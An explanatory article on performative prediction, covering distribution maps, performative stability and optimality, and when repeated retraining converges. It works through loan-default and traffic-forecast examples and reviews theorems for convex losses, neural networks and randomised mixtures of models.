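# Performative prediction: models that change what they predict, and what this means for certified AI agents

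## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it predicts?

A prediction is performative when people act on it and their action changes the outcome. Economists and sociologists have discussed such predictions for about a century, and since 2020 machine learning researchers have built a mathematical theory of them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an act, as when a person apologizes by saying "I apologize." The theory now extends to AI agents, which are programs that choose actions. A proof that an agent is safe holds for some description of its environment, but the environment may change once the agent is operating, and the proof may then no longer apply.

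In the standard example, a bank's model estimates from an applicant's financial record that the applicant has a raised risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk further. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the machine-learning theory, calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the borrower defaults, the bank's records show that the forecast was correct, but not how the loan would have gone at an ordinary rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues think the bank could perhaps fix this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. They think a second effect is harder to fix, because customers who know about the model may change their payment habits to get a better score. The later section on deliberate adaptation covers this effect.

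Other predictions become wrong because people act on them. For example, after a concert, a navigation service might predict that a small country road will be faster than the main road, which an accident has narrowed. The prediction might well have been right if nobody had seen it, but many drivers take the country road, and it fills up until it is no longer faster.

### From one distribution to a map of distributions

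In ordinary supervised learning a data point z is a pair (x, y). The features x are what the bank knows about an applicant, and the outcome y is what happens later, here default or repayment. A model is a list of adjustable numbers, written θ, that turns features into a prediction. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on the data point z; a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The data come from a distribution D, which fixes how often each combination of features and outcome turns up. Training means looking for the θ with the lowest risk, the average loss over D:

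Risk(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], z ∼ D

Here E stands for the average, and z ∼ D means that z is drawn from D. On the right-hand side, D does not depend on θ. This is harmless for a model that forecasts rain.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution with a distribution map, a rule that assigns to each deployed model θ the distribution D(θ) of data that appears once the model is in use. Both parts of a data point may move. The bank's interest rate changes outcomes, while customers who alter their payment habits change features. The natural score for a model is then its performative risk, its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

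PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], z ∼ D(θ)

The model is now both what is being evaluated and a cause of the data used to evaluate it, so the usual theory of training no longer applies. The bank also generally does not know the map from θ to D(θ), since it observes data only for the model it has deployed.

It helps to pull the two roles apart. The two-argument risk is the average loss of a model θ′ on the data produced by a possibly different model θ:

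DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ ℓ(z; θ′) ], z ∼ D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call DPR(θ, θ′) the decoupled performative risk. The first argument, θ, is the model whose deployment produces the data, and the second, θ′, is the model evaluated on that data. When the two models are the same, DPR(θ, θ) is the performative risk. A bank that fits a new model to last year's loans searches over θ′ while θ stays fixed at last year's model.

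Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin, and the same example can describe a bank's loan applicants. Half the applicants have weak records (x = +1) and half have sound ones (x = −1). The model's predicted probability of default is ½ + θx, so a larger θ means a larger predicted gap between the two groups. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ sets the difference between the groups that exists regardless of the model, and ε sets how strongly outcomes react to the model. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, default rates are unrealistically high for a bank, but the arithmetic is simple.

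While the bank treats everyone alike (θ = 0), 70% of the weak group and 30% of the sound group default. The best fit to those data is θ = 0.2, which predicts exactly 70% and 30%. The bank deploys it, and the rates move to 75% and 25%. The average squared errors are:

| Model that produced the data (θ) | Model under evaluation (θ′) | DPR(θ, θ′) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2100 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1900 |
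| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The first row shows the loss the bank expected when it finished training, and the second shows the performative risk, the loss it got after deployment. The third shows that another model would now fit better, so the bank has a reason to retrain, which will change the rates again. The loss fell after deployment even though the forecast probabilities had become less accurate, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. But more of the weak applicants now default. Performative risk can be low even when the model harms the people whose outcomes it predicts, unless the loss includes that harm.

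### How strongly the data react

General claims about D(θ) require a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. Each distribution can be thought of as a heap of earth with total mass one, piled highest where data are most common. The distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

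In the miniature bank, raising the weak group's default rate from 70% to 75% means moving 5% of that group's probability from "repays" (y = 0) to "defaults" (y = 1), a distance of one. In the sound group, the same share moves in the opposite direction. Averaged over both groups, the distance between D(0) and D(0.2) is 0.05.

A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

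W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

where W is the earth mover's distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The sensitivity is the smallest ε for which this holds, in other words the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model. In the miniature bank a change of 0.2 in θ shifted the data by 0.05, a ratio of 0.25, which is the ε in the formula for the default rate. With ε = 0 every model produces the same data and ordinary supervised learning returns.

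This definition takes the worst case over all pairs of models, so a population that barely reacts to most changes but reacts sharply to one has a high ε. The value of ε also depends on units. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes the same shift in incomes count for a thousand times as much. Readers therefore can't judge from ε whether the reaction is large unless they also know the scale of the data and the model.

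The assumption that the sensitivity ε is finite rules out reactions that jump abruptly when the model changes slightly. For example, if every driver takes whichever road the service predicts will be faster, however small the predicted advantage, a tiny change to the model can move all of them from one road to the other.

### Drift and Goodhart's law

The data a model receives can change after deployment, which practitioners call concept drift. It has many causes. In a recession, for example, more borrowers default whichever model the bank uses. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls changes induced by a predictive model performative drift and all others intrinsic drift. One stream of data can contain both. The usual remedy for either is to retrain the model on recent data. Retraining has no effect on a recession, but if the model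 caused the shift, the retrained model shifts the data again.

Standard drift detectors can show that a distribution has changed, but not whether the model caused the change. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment to test this. For part of the stream, their detector replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, alternating predictions between blocks across the range of a feature. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions between blocks. If cases in a block become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, and the increase moves with that prediction after each swap, the predictions are the likely cause. In simulations, the method detected feedback more reliably when the feedback was stronger and the interval between swaps was longer, but it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without any feedback. Outside a simulation, it would also give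 some real applicants arbitrary predictions.

The experiment is a counterfactual test of whether a different prediction would have led to different data. The sociologist Michael Biggs applies the same test to beliefs in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). In his example, a teacher's high opinion of a student counts as self-fulfilling only if a low opinion would have led to worse results. If the student would have done equally well either way, the opinion was accurate but not self-fulfilling.

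Performativity also overlaps with Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If families learn that a model uses the number of books at home to predict school success, and they buy books in response, the book count becomes a less reliable sign of how much a family values learning. But Goodhart's law requires somebody to aim at the measure. The forecast for the country road fails even though the drivers just want to get home and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, are not trying to manipulate anything.

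### What the basic map assumes

The map D(θ) is a strong simplification. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that it treats deployment as the only cause of change in the data, which excludes other causes such as recessions. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the map is fixed, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The environment's response therefore doesn't depend on earlier models, and it is complete by the time anyone collects data.

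This is roughly plausible for a road after a concert, because congestion builds within minutes and is gone by morning. It fits lending less well, because a borrower who defaulted under last year's model carries the default into this year's application, whatever model the bank now uses. A later section covers environments with memory. The simple map is still useful, because even with it the behaviour of retraining is far from obvious.

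### Public forecasts that come true

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry that predictions change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) named the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself true. In the sociologist Robert Merton's fictitious example, a solvent bank fails in 1932 because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. Merton contrasts the rumour with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. His definition requires a belief that is false at first and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. Performative prediction is broader, since a model may have any degree of accuracy before deployment. Merton mentions the self-defeating case only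 in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy".

In 1954 two papers answered Morgenstern's pessimism mathematically. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices. They asked whether a forecaster can publish a prediction, let people react to it, and still be right. Let P be the published forecast, say a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(P) be the share that results once voters have read it. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As P rises from 0 to 1, the result therefore starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If R is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, then R(P) = P for some P, and that forecast comes true when published. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at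 once.

Suppose voters favour the underdog, so that a candidate gets 60% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%, and a quarter of a point less for every point the forecast is above 50%. If the forecast is 60%, the candidate gets 57.5% and the forecast is wrong, but a forecast of 58% is exactly right.

The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. In a richer setting, a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. A correct forecast can also fail to exist when R is not continuous. For example,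 if all drivers take the country road when the forecast puts fewer than half of them there, and none take it otherwise, every definite forecast is wrong.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the last problem by letting the forecaster randomise. A service that tosses a coin each evening to choose between forecasts of 49% and 50% will see the road full half the time and empty half the time, so its forecasts are right on average to within half a point. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that pass this test and many stricter ones, using only observed data and however abruptly people react, provided the outcomes stay within a bounded range. Being right on average is a modest achievement, though, since the service in the example still misses by about half of all drivers every evening. Perdomo also argues that the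 problem is central to the Lucas critique, the 1976 argument that economic models fitted under one policy give misleading predictions about another because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the economists of 1954 had in mind one central forecast about a whole economy, whereas a deployed machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and the shift in the data is the sum of many individual reactions. The model also comes from a limited family, such as the straight-line rules in the miniature bank, and that family may contain no model whose predictions all come true. Perdomo and colleagues therefore ask for less than Simon did. They look for a performatively stable model, one that fits the data its own deployment produces at least as well as any other model in its family would.

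## Does repeated retraining settle on a stable model?

In the notation of the previous section, a model θ is performatively stable if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′. If a bank deploys a stable model and retrains on the loans that follow, it gets the same model back. Repeated retraining is the obvious way to look for a stable model. It finds one if people react weakly enough to the model and the loss has the right shape. Otherwise retraining can cycle forever, and sometimes no stable model exists.

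Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data from D(θ). Starting from θ₀, the bank deploys θ₁ = G(θ₀), then θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. A stable model is a fixed point, where G(θ) = θ. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to check because it concerns only one model and the data it produces. The bank can deploy the model, retrain, and see whether anything changes. To check that a model has the lowest performative risk, the bank would also have to know how people react to every other model.

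### Retraining in the miniature bank

In the coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, which served above as a miniature bank, retraining settles quickly. Keep μ = 0.2 and make the reaction slightly weaker than before, with ε = 0.2. The true probability of default is then ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, and the model that fits these data best is

G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ

If the bank starts by treating everyone alike, the weak applicants (x = +1) fare as follows:

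| Round | Deployed θ | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Limit | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

Each prediction is the default rate from the previous round. Deploying it changes the rate again, but by only a fifth as much as the previous change, so θ approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the prediction matches the outcome it causes, since 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25, and retraining changes nothing. For other values of μ and ε, the stable model is μ/(1 − ε).

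The match is exact because the bank's family of models includes one that predicts both groups correctly. In a family without such a model, a stable model would still make errors, but no other model in the family would make smaller ones on the same data. A stable model also need not have the lowest performative risk, and in this example it does not, as the next section explains.

### When convergence is certain

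Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the distribution map is ε-sensitive, as defined above, and the loss meets two conditions.

The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the model. For any fixed data point z, the graph of the loss against θ must then curve upward at least as much as a parabola:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′) · (θ − θ′) + (γ/2) ‖θ − θ′‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter of the model. If γ is large, the average loss rises steeply on all sides of the best model, so that model is easy to identify from the data.

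The loss must also be β-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in either the model or the data point. If β is small, a slight shift in the data has little effect on which way the model should move.

Under these conditions, for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below one, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most this factor. The squared error in the miniature bank has γ = 2 and β = 2, so the factor is 0.2, which is exactly the rate in the table.

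Retraining once from each of two models, θ and θ′, gives G(θ) and G(θ′). The proof bounds the distance r between these new models by comparing the slope of the average loss at G(θ′) on two sets of data.

1. On the data from D(θ), the best model is G(θ), at distance r. By strong convexity, the average loss at G(θ′) slopes down towards G(θ) with a steepness of at least γr.
2. On the data from D(θ′), the best model is G(θ′) itself, so the average loss there does not slope down towards G(θ) or any other permitted model.
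3. The two slopes therefore differ by at least γr, and the only cause of the difference is the shift in the data. By sensitivity, the data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average. By joint smoothness, each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. The slopes therefore differ by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
4. It follows that γr ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality above.

Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that bring points closer together, then implies that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. There can't be two stable models, because a round of retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

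When the factor εβ/γ is 0.5, an initial error of 1 falls below 0.01 in seven rounds, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. With a factor of 0.9 this takes 44 rounds, and with 0.99 it takes 459, which is 38 years for a bank that retrains monthly. A better proof could not improve these figures in general, because *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that some problems satisfying the same conditions converge no faster than this factor allows.

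The ratio εβ/γ is also easier to interpret than ε alone, because ε depends on the units of the data. Changing to units that make ε a thousand times larger makes β a thousand times smaller, so the ratio stays the same. A ratio below one means that the reaction is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model.

The work of 1954 showed that a self-consistent public forecast exists but not how to find it. The theorem shows that repeated retraining finds it when reactions are weak. In the underdog example, suppose that each forecast repeats the result of the previous election and voters react the same way every time. The forecasts run 50%, 60%, 57.5% and 58.1%, approaching 58%, the forecast that comes true when published.

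### How retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the conditions can simply be dropped. If the loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, retraining can cycle however weak the reaction is. In their example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, with β positive. Suppose ε = 0.001. Deploying θ = 1 produces the outcome 0.001, for which the loss increases with θ, so retraining gives θ = −1. That model produces the outcome −0.001, for which the loss decreases with θ, so retraining gives θ = 1 again. Because the loss is a straight line in θ, any slope, however slight, puts its minimum at one end of the range. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining from any other starting point alternates between 1 and −1.

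Even with a strongly convex loss, repeated retraining may not settle if the reaction to the model is too strong. Suppose that when a service forecasts that a share θ of drivers will take a road, a share 1 − θ take it, and that the loss is half the squared error. Then ε, β and γ all equal one, so the ratio is exactly one. If the service forecasts 30%, then 70% of drivers take the road. After retraining, it forecasts 70% the next evening, and 30% take the road. The forecasts alternate forever, although a forecast of 50% would come true.

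In both examples a stable model exists, but retraining does not reach it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one stable model exists, however strong the reaction, if the loss is convex and continuous, the possible models form a bounded, closed and convex set, and the sensitivity is finite.

There may be no stable model when a small change in the model can change the data abruptly. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. This is the case of the all-or-nothing drivers in the previous section, with an outcome of 1 meaning a full road. A forecast of 0 fills the road, so retraining gives a forecast of 1. That forecast empties the road, and the next retraining gives 0 again. Retraining keeps alternating between 0 and 1 because no forecast matches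 the outcome it produces.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common in practice because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff. For example, a school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help. A cutoff does not always make the distribution map jump. If thousands of students have scores spread over a wide range, a slight change in the model moves only a few across the cutoff, and the data as a whole shift gradually. The jump is a serious problem when many people share one score, as the drivers do when they all read the same forecast.

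### Finding a stable model when reactions are strong

When εβ/γ is one or more and the data change without jumps as the model changes, a stable model exists but retraining may not find it. If the model has a single parameter, a stable one is easy to find another way. In the road example, retraining raises a forecast of 30% and lowers a forecast of 70%, so a stable forecast lies between them, and the service can find it by repeatedly halving the interval.

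With many parameters, no such shortcut works in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once the ratio is slightly above one. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows an efficient method for these hardest problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. The result holds even when the loss is a squared distance and the data shift linearly with the model. How close to one the difficulty begins depends on how precise the solution must be. They also proved that any method that works by retraining may need exponentially many rounds. These results describe the worst case, so a bank with a ratio of 1.5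 might still find a stable model quickly.

The bank could instead force the ratio below one by adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which increases γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful solutions. In the miniature bank, adding θ² to the loss doubles γ to 4, while the part of β that the proof uses, which concerns changes in the data, stays at 2. The factor falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so retraining converges faster, but to θ = 0.11 instead of 0.25. The model then predicts that 61% of weak applicants will default, when 72% do. It is stable only for the penalised loss, and the bank would see the error in its records every year.

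### Small steps and limited data

Full retraining finds the best model for the current data in every round. A cheaper method, repeated gradient descent, moves the current model a short way downhill and deploys the result:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · E[ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) ], z ∼ D(θₜ)

The step size η sets how far the model moves. If a step leads outside the set of permitted models, the method uses the nearest permitted one. The bank needs only the gradient of the loss on the data it already has, not knowledge of how the data would change with θ.

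Perdomo and colleagues prove that this also converges to the stable model, provided that η is at most 2/(β + γ) and

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

In the miniature bank with η = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.38, so ε = 0.2 satisfies the condition. Each step reduces the error by 16%, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 27 steps, compared with three rounds of full retraining. A step is easier to compute than a full retraining round, but each one still requires a deployment and fresh data.

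Even for very small steps, this condition is stricter than the one for full retraining. When β = γ, it requires ε to be below ½ instead of below 1. Perdomo and colleagues did not know whether the stricter condition was necessary or only came from their proof. As Farina and Perdomo recount, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) and Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2023) later proved that stochastic gradient descent, which uses freshly drawn data points for each step, converges whenever εβ/γ is below 1.

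So far the bank has fitted its models to the exact distribution D(θ). In reality it has a limited number of loans per round. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on samples still comes within any chosen distance δ of the stable model and stays there, if ε is below γ/(2β) and each round supplies on the order of

(1/(εδ))ᵐ

data points, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. Here m is the number of entries in a data point. Suppose εδ = 0.1. The miniature bank has one feature and one outcome, so m = 2 and the expression equals 100. With ten features and one outcome it equals 100 billion, more loans than any bank will ever make.

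This many loans is enough, but the bank may not need so many. The proof requires the sample to be close to the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, which takes a huge sample when the data have many dimensions. Retraining only requires the sample to lead to nearly the right model, which is a much weaker condition. Farina and Perdomo have since proved a bound without the exponential growth, for a modified form of retraining that uses all past data and ends with a random mixture of models.

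### Neural networks

The conditions on the loss exclude most modern models. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but a neural network generally has more than one best set of parameters, because swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. The loss is usually still well behaved as a function of the prediction. Squared error, for example, is a parabola in the predicted value whatever the model.

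Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, state their conditions in terms of predictions, because an applicant reacts to a score and not to the parameters behind it. They treat the data distribution as a function of the prediction function f. They measure the distance ‖f − f′‖ between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions, over the population as it was before any deployment.

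Their theorem requires the loss to be γ-strongly convex in the prediction and its slope with respect to the prediction never to exceed a number M. The data must satisfy

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε · ‖f − f′‖²

where χ² is the Pearson divergence. If D(f) and D(f′) have densities p and p′, it is the integral of (p′ − p)²/p. This ε again measures sensitivity, but on a different scale from the earlier one. Finally, the average squared difference between two models over the original population must be at most C times the average over the data that any deployed model produces. This holds if no deployment makes any kind of case more than C times rarer than it was originally.

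Retraining then converges if √(Cε) · M/γ is below one. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C from the condition by measuring how much models differ on the data from the deployed model instead of on the original population.

The theorem assumes less about the loss but more about the data. The Pearson divergence is infinite if deployment leads to cases that did not occur before, so the theorem rules out applicants moving to combinations of features that nobody had. The earth mover's distance would allow such moves, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that retraining can then cycle however small the sensitivity is. In their counterexample, the model is essentially one number a between 1 and 3. Deploying it moves everyone to a point where the best next model is 3.75/a, so retraining that starts at 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5.

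The theorem also assumes that the family of models is convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of two models always gives the predictions of another model in the family. Networks of a fixed size do not have this property. For these networks, with squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove only that retraining comes close to a stable classifier. The remaining distance depends on how well the networks can approximate the best possible predictions. The condition is also twice as strict, requiring 2√(Cε) · M/γ to be below one, and each round must find the best network for the current data, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

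This condition is demanding. Suppose a bank rejects each applicant with probability f(x) + r, where f(x) is the predicted risk, between 0 and 1 − r, and r is a fixed minimum. A random draw from the original population replaces each rejected applicant. With the squared error, the condition for a convex family becomes (1 − r)/r < 1, so r must exceed one half. For neural networks, r must exceed two thirds, so the bank has to reject more than two thirds of applicants even if the model predicts no risk. In simulations with r = 0.7 and 0.9, Mofakhami and colleagues found that retraining settled on a stable model with small networks of several sizes. They note that retraining might also settle for lower values of r, which the theorem doesn't cover.

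### Learning from older data

All the methods so far fit each new model only to data from the latest deployment, so they can easily overshoot. Khorsandi and colleagues propose training on a combination of recent datasets. In a version of the neural-network setting with C close to one, they prove that an equal mix of the last two datasets guarantees convergence for ratios up to about 1.155, instead of 1.

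The gain is modest, but in the road example with a ratio of exactly one, it makes the forecast settle instead of cycling. After forecasts of 30% and 70%, the service has seen 70% and 30% of drivers take the road. The average is 50%, which is the stable forecast. If the service keeps averaging, the forecast moves away for a while, to 40%, 55% and 52.5%, but the swings shrink and it returns to 50%.

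The all-or-nothing drivers remain a problem even if the service trains on its entire history, so that each forecast is the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on. They approach ½, but the road keeps alternating between full and empty, because a forecast slightly below ½ fills it and a forecast of ½ empties it.

### Random mixtures of models

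Farina and Perdomo show that this sequence has nevertheless settled in a weaker sense. Suppose the service no longer commits to one model but draws a model at random each evening from a fixed mixture. The drivers see and react to the forecast of the model that was drawn. The mixture is δ-stable if

average of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average of DPR(θ, θ′) + δ for every θ′

where both averages run over the models θ in the mixture. On the left, each model meets the data that it produced. On the right, one fixed model θ′ meets all of those data pooled together. If δ is small, the pooled data give the service almost no reason to replace the mixture with a fixed model.

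For the all-or-nothing drivers, the previous section's coin toss is an equal mixture of the forecasts 0.49 and 0.50. A forecast of 0.49 fills the road and has a squared error of 0.51² = 0.2601, while 0.50 empties it and has a squared error of 0.25, so the mixture's average loss is 0.25505. In the pooled data the road is full half the time, so the best fixed forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore nearly stable, since its loss is only 0.00505 higher.

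Yet each forecast still misses by about one half, so stability is a poor guide to accuracy. Randomising does not cause this error, because any single published forecast would also miss by at least one half. If the service sorted its records by forecast, it would also see that the road was full every time it announced 49%. The mixture passes the test only because the test pools all evenings and allows a single replacement forecast for all of them.

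Farina and Perdomo prove that mixtures like this can be obtained in very general settings. Their argument uses regret, a measure from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a model in each round and then receives a data point. Regret is the total loss of the chosen models minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows, even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data point.

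A population that reacts to the deployed model is never worse than such an adversary, so the regret guarantee holds however people react. The loss on the observed data points differs from the average loss over D(θ) by chance, but these differences average out to zero because each data point is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces. An equal mixture of all T deployed models is therefore δ-stable on average over the random data, with δ equal to the regret divided by T. This holds even if the sensitivity is infinite and deployment changes both features and outcomes. The coin-tossing forecaster in Perdomo's 2025 work faced people who changed only outcomes.

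If the loss is γ-strongly convex and its gradient never exceeds a number Γ in length, retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm, and the mixture has a gap of at most

(Γ²/2γ) · (ln T + 1)/T

For the road forecasts, Γ and γ are both 2, so the gap is at most 0.056 after 100 evenings and 0.008 after 1,000. Gradient descent works even for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, and the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

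Mixing does not make every sequence of models stable, so the choice of algorithm matters. In the road example, retraining on only the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. An equal mixture of these two forecasts has a loss of 1, because each is as wrong as possible, while a fixed forecast of ½ would have a loss of 0.25 on the same evenings.

### The cost of a stable mixture

A stable mixture has practical drawbacks. Two identical applicants may get different scores because the bank drew different models for them, and the bank may find this hard to defend to either applicant. Building the mixture also takes many deployments. If the loss is only convex, reaching a gap of 0.001 with gradient descent takes on the order of a million deployments, ignoring constant factors. A large platform might deploy a few dozen new models a year.

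A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of deployments to about d · ln(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and a gap of 0.001, this is about 70, again ignoring constant and smaller logarithmic factors. The method deploys a model and measures the average gradient on the data it produces. This gradient rules out a large part of the remaining candidate models, and the next model deployed comes from the middle of those left. A final calculation, which needs no further deployments, determines how often the mixture should use each model. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when δ is at most 1/d, no method can do much better for every distribution map. However, the number of deployments grows in proportion to d, so a network with millions of parameters would need too many for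 the method to be practical.

Sometimes the bank can avoid randomising. Farina and Perdomo show that if the three conditions of the 2020 theorem hold and εβ/γ is at most one, the bank can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. The mixture must meet a slightly stronger form of stability, which mixtures from their method do. The result covers a ratio of exactly one, where ordinary retraining can cycle. Averaging does not help when the data jump. For example, the average of 0.49 and 0.50 is 0.495, and if a service published that number every evening, the road would be full every time.

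The guarantee for mixtures also requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest when the model θ is as far as possible from the outcome z. Suppose that z always equals the deployed θ, a number between 0 and 1. Every deployed model then has a loss of 1, and so does every mixture. But for any mixture, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have had an average loss of at most 0.75 on the same data, which is at least 0.25 lower. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the guarantees for retraining and gradient descent do not cover neural networks.

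The guarantees also weaken when the model is an agent. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) found that a mixture of policies can fail to be stable in the full sense, for reasons a later section explains.

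## Is a stable model a good model?

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its deployment produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all permitted models. To find one, the bank has to minimise DPR(θ, θ), in which changing θ changes both the model and the data.

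In the coin example, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), whereas the stable model is μ/(1 − ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the optimum is 1/3 and the stable model is 0.25. The two compare as follows:

| | Stable model (θ = 0.25) | Optimal model (θ = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate, weak applicants | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual default rate, weak applicants | 75% | 76.7% |
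| Loss because outcomes are uncertain | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Loss because predicted rates are wrong | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted default rates differ from the actual ones. It overstates the risk of the weak applicants and understates that of the sound ones, which adds 0.0044 to its loss. But the exaggerated forecasts also push default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the loss by 0.0086, about twice as much.

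If the effect were the same size but moved outcomes against the forecast, the optimal model would be too cautious. The stable model would correctly predict a default rate of 66.7% for weak applicants. The optimal model would predict 64.3% when the actual rate was 67.1%, because a higher forecast would push the rate towards 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

A bank that reached the optimum in the original example would move away from it the next time it retrained. The best fit to the data from θ = 1/3 is θ = 0.267, with an expected loss of 0.1789. Once the bank deploys that model, the loss rises to 0.1860. Further retraining brings θ back to 0.25 and raises the loss to 0.1875.

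### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies close to every optimal one if people react weakly and the loss is well behaved:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here θ_PO is an optimal model, θ_PS is a stable one, and L is the most the loss can change per unit change in a data point. As before, ε is the sensitivity and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward. The argument has three steps, in which r is the distance between θ_PO and θ_PS.

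1. On the data from the stable model, the stable model has the lowest loss. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least γr²/2.
2. Deploying the optimal model instead would shift the data by at most εr, which lowers that model's loss by at most Lεr.
3. The optimal model has the lower performative risk, so the saving in step 2 must at least cover the excess in step 1. Therefore γr²/2 ≤ Lεr, and r is at most 2Lε/γ.

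The same steps limit how much loss the bank could save by switching. The saving is at most Lεr − γr²/2, which is no more than (Lε)²/(2γ) for any r.

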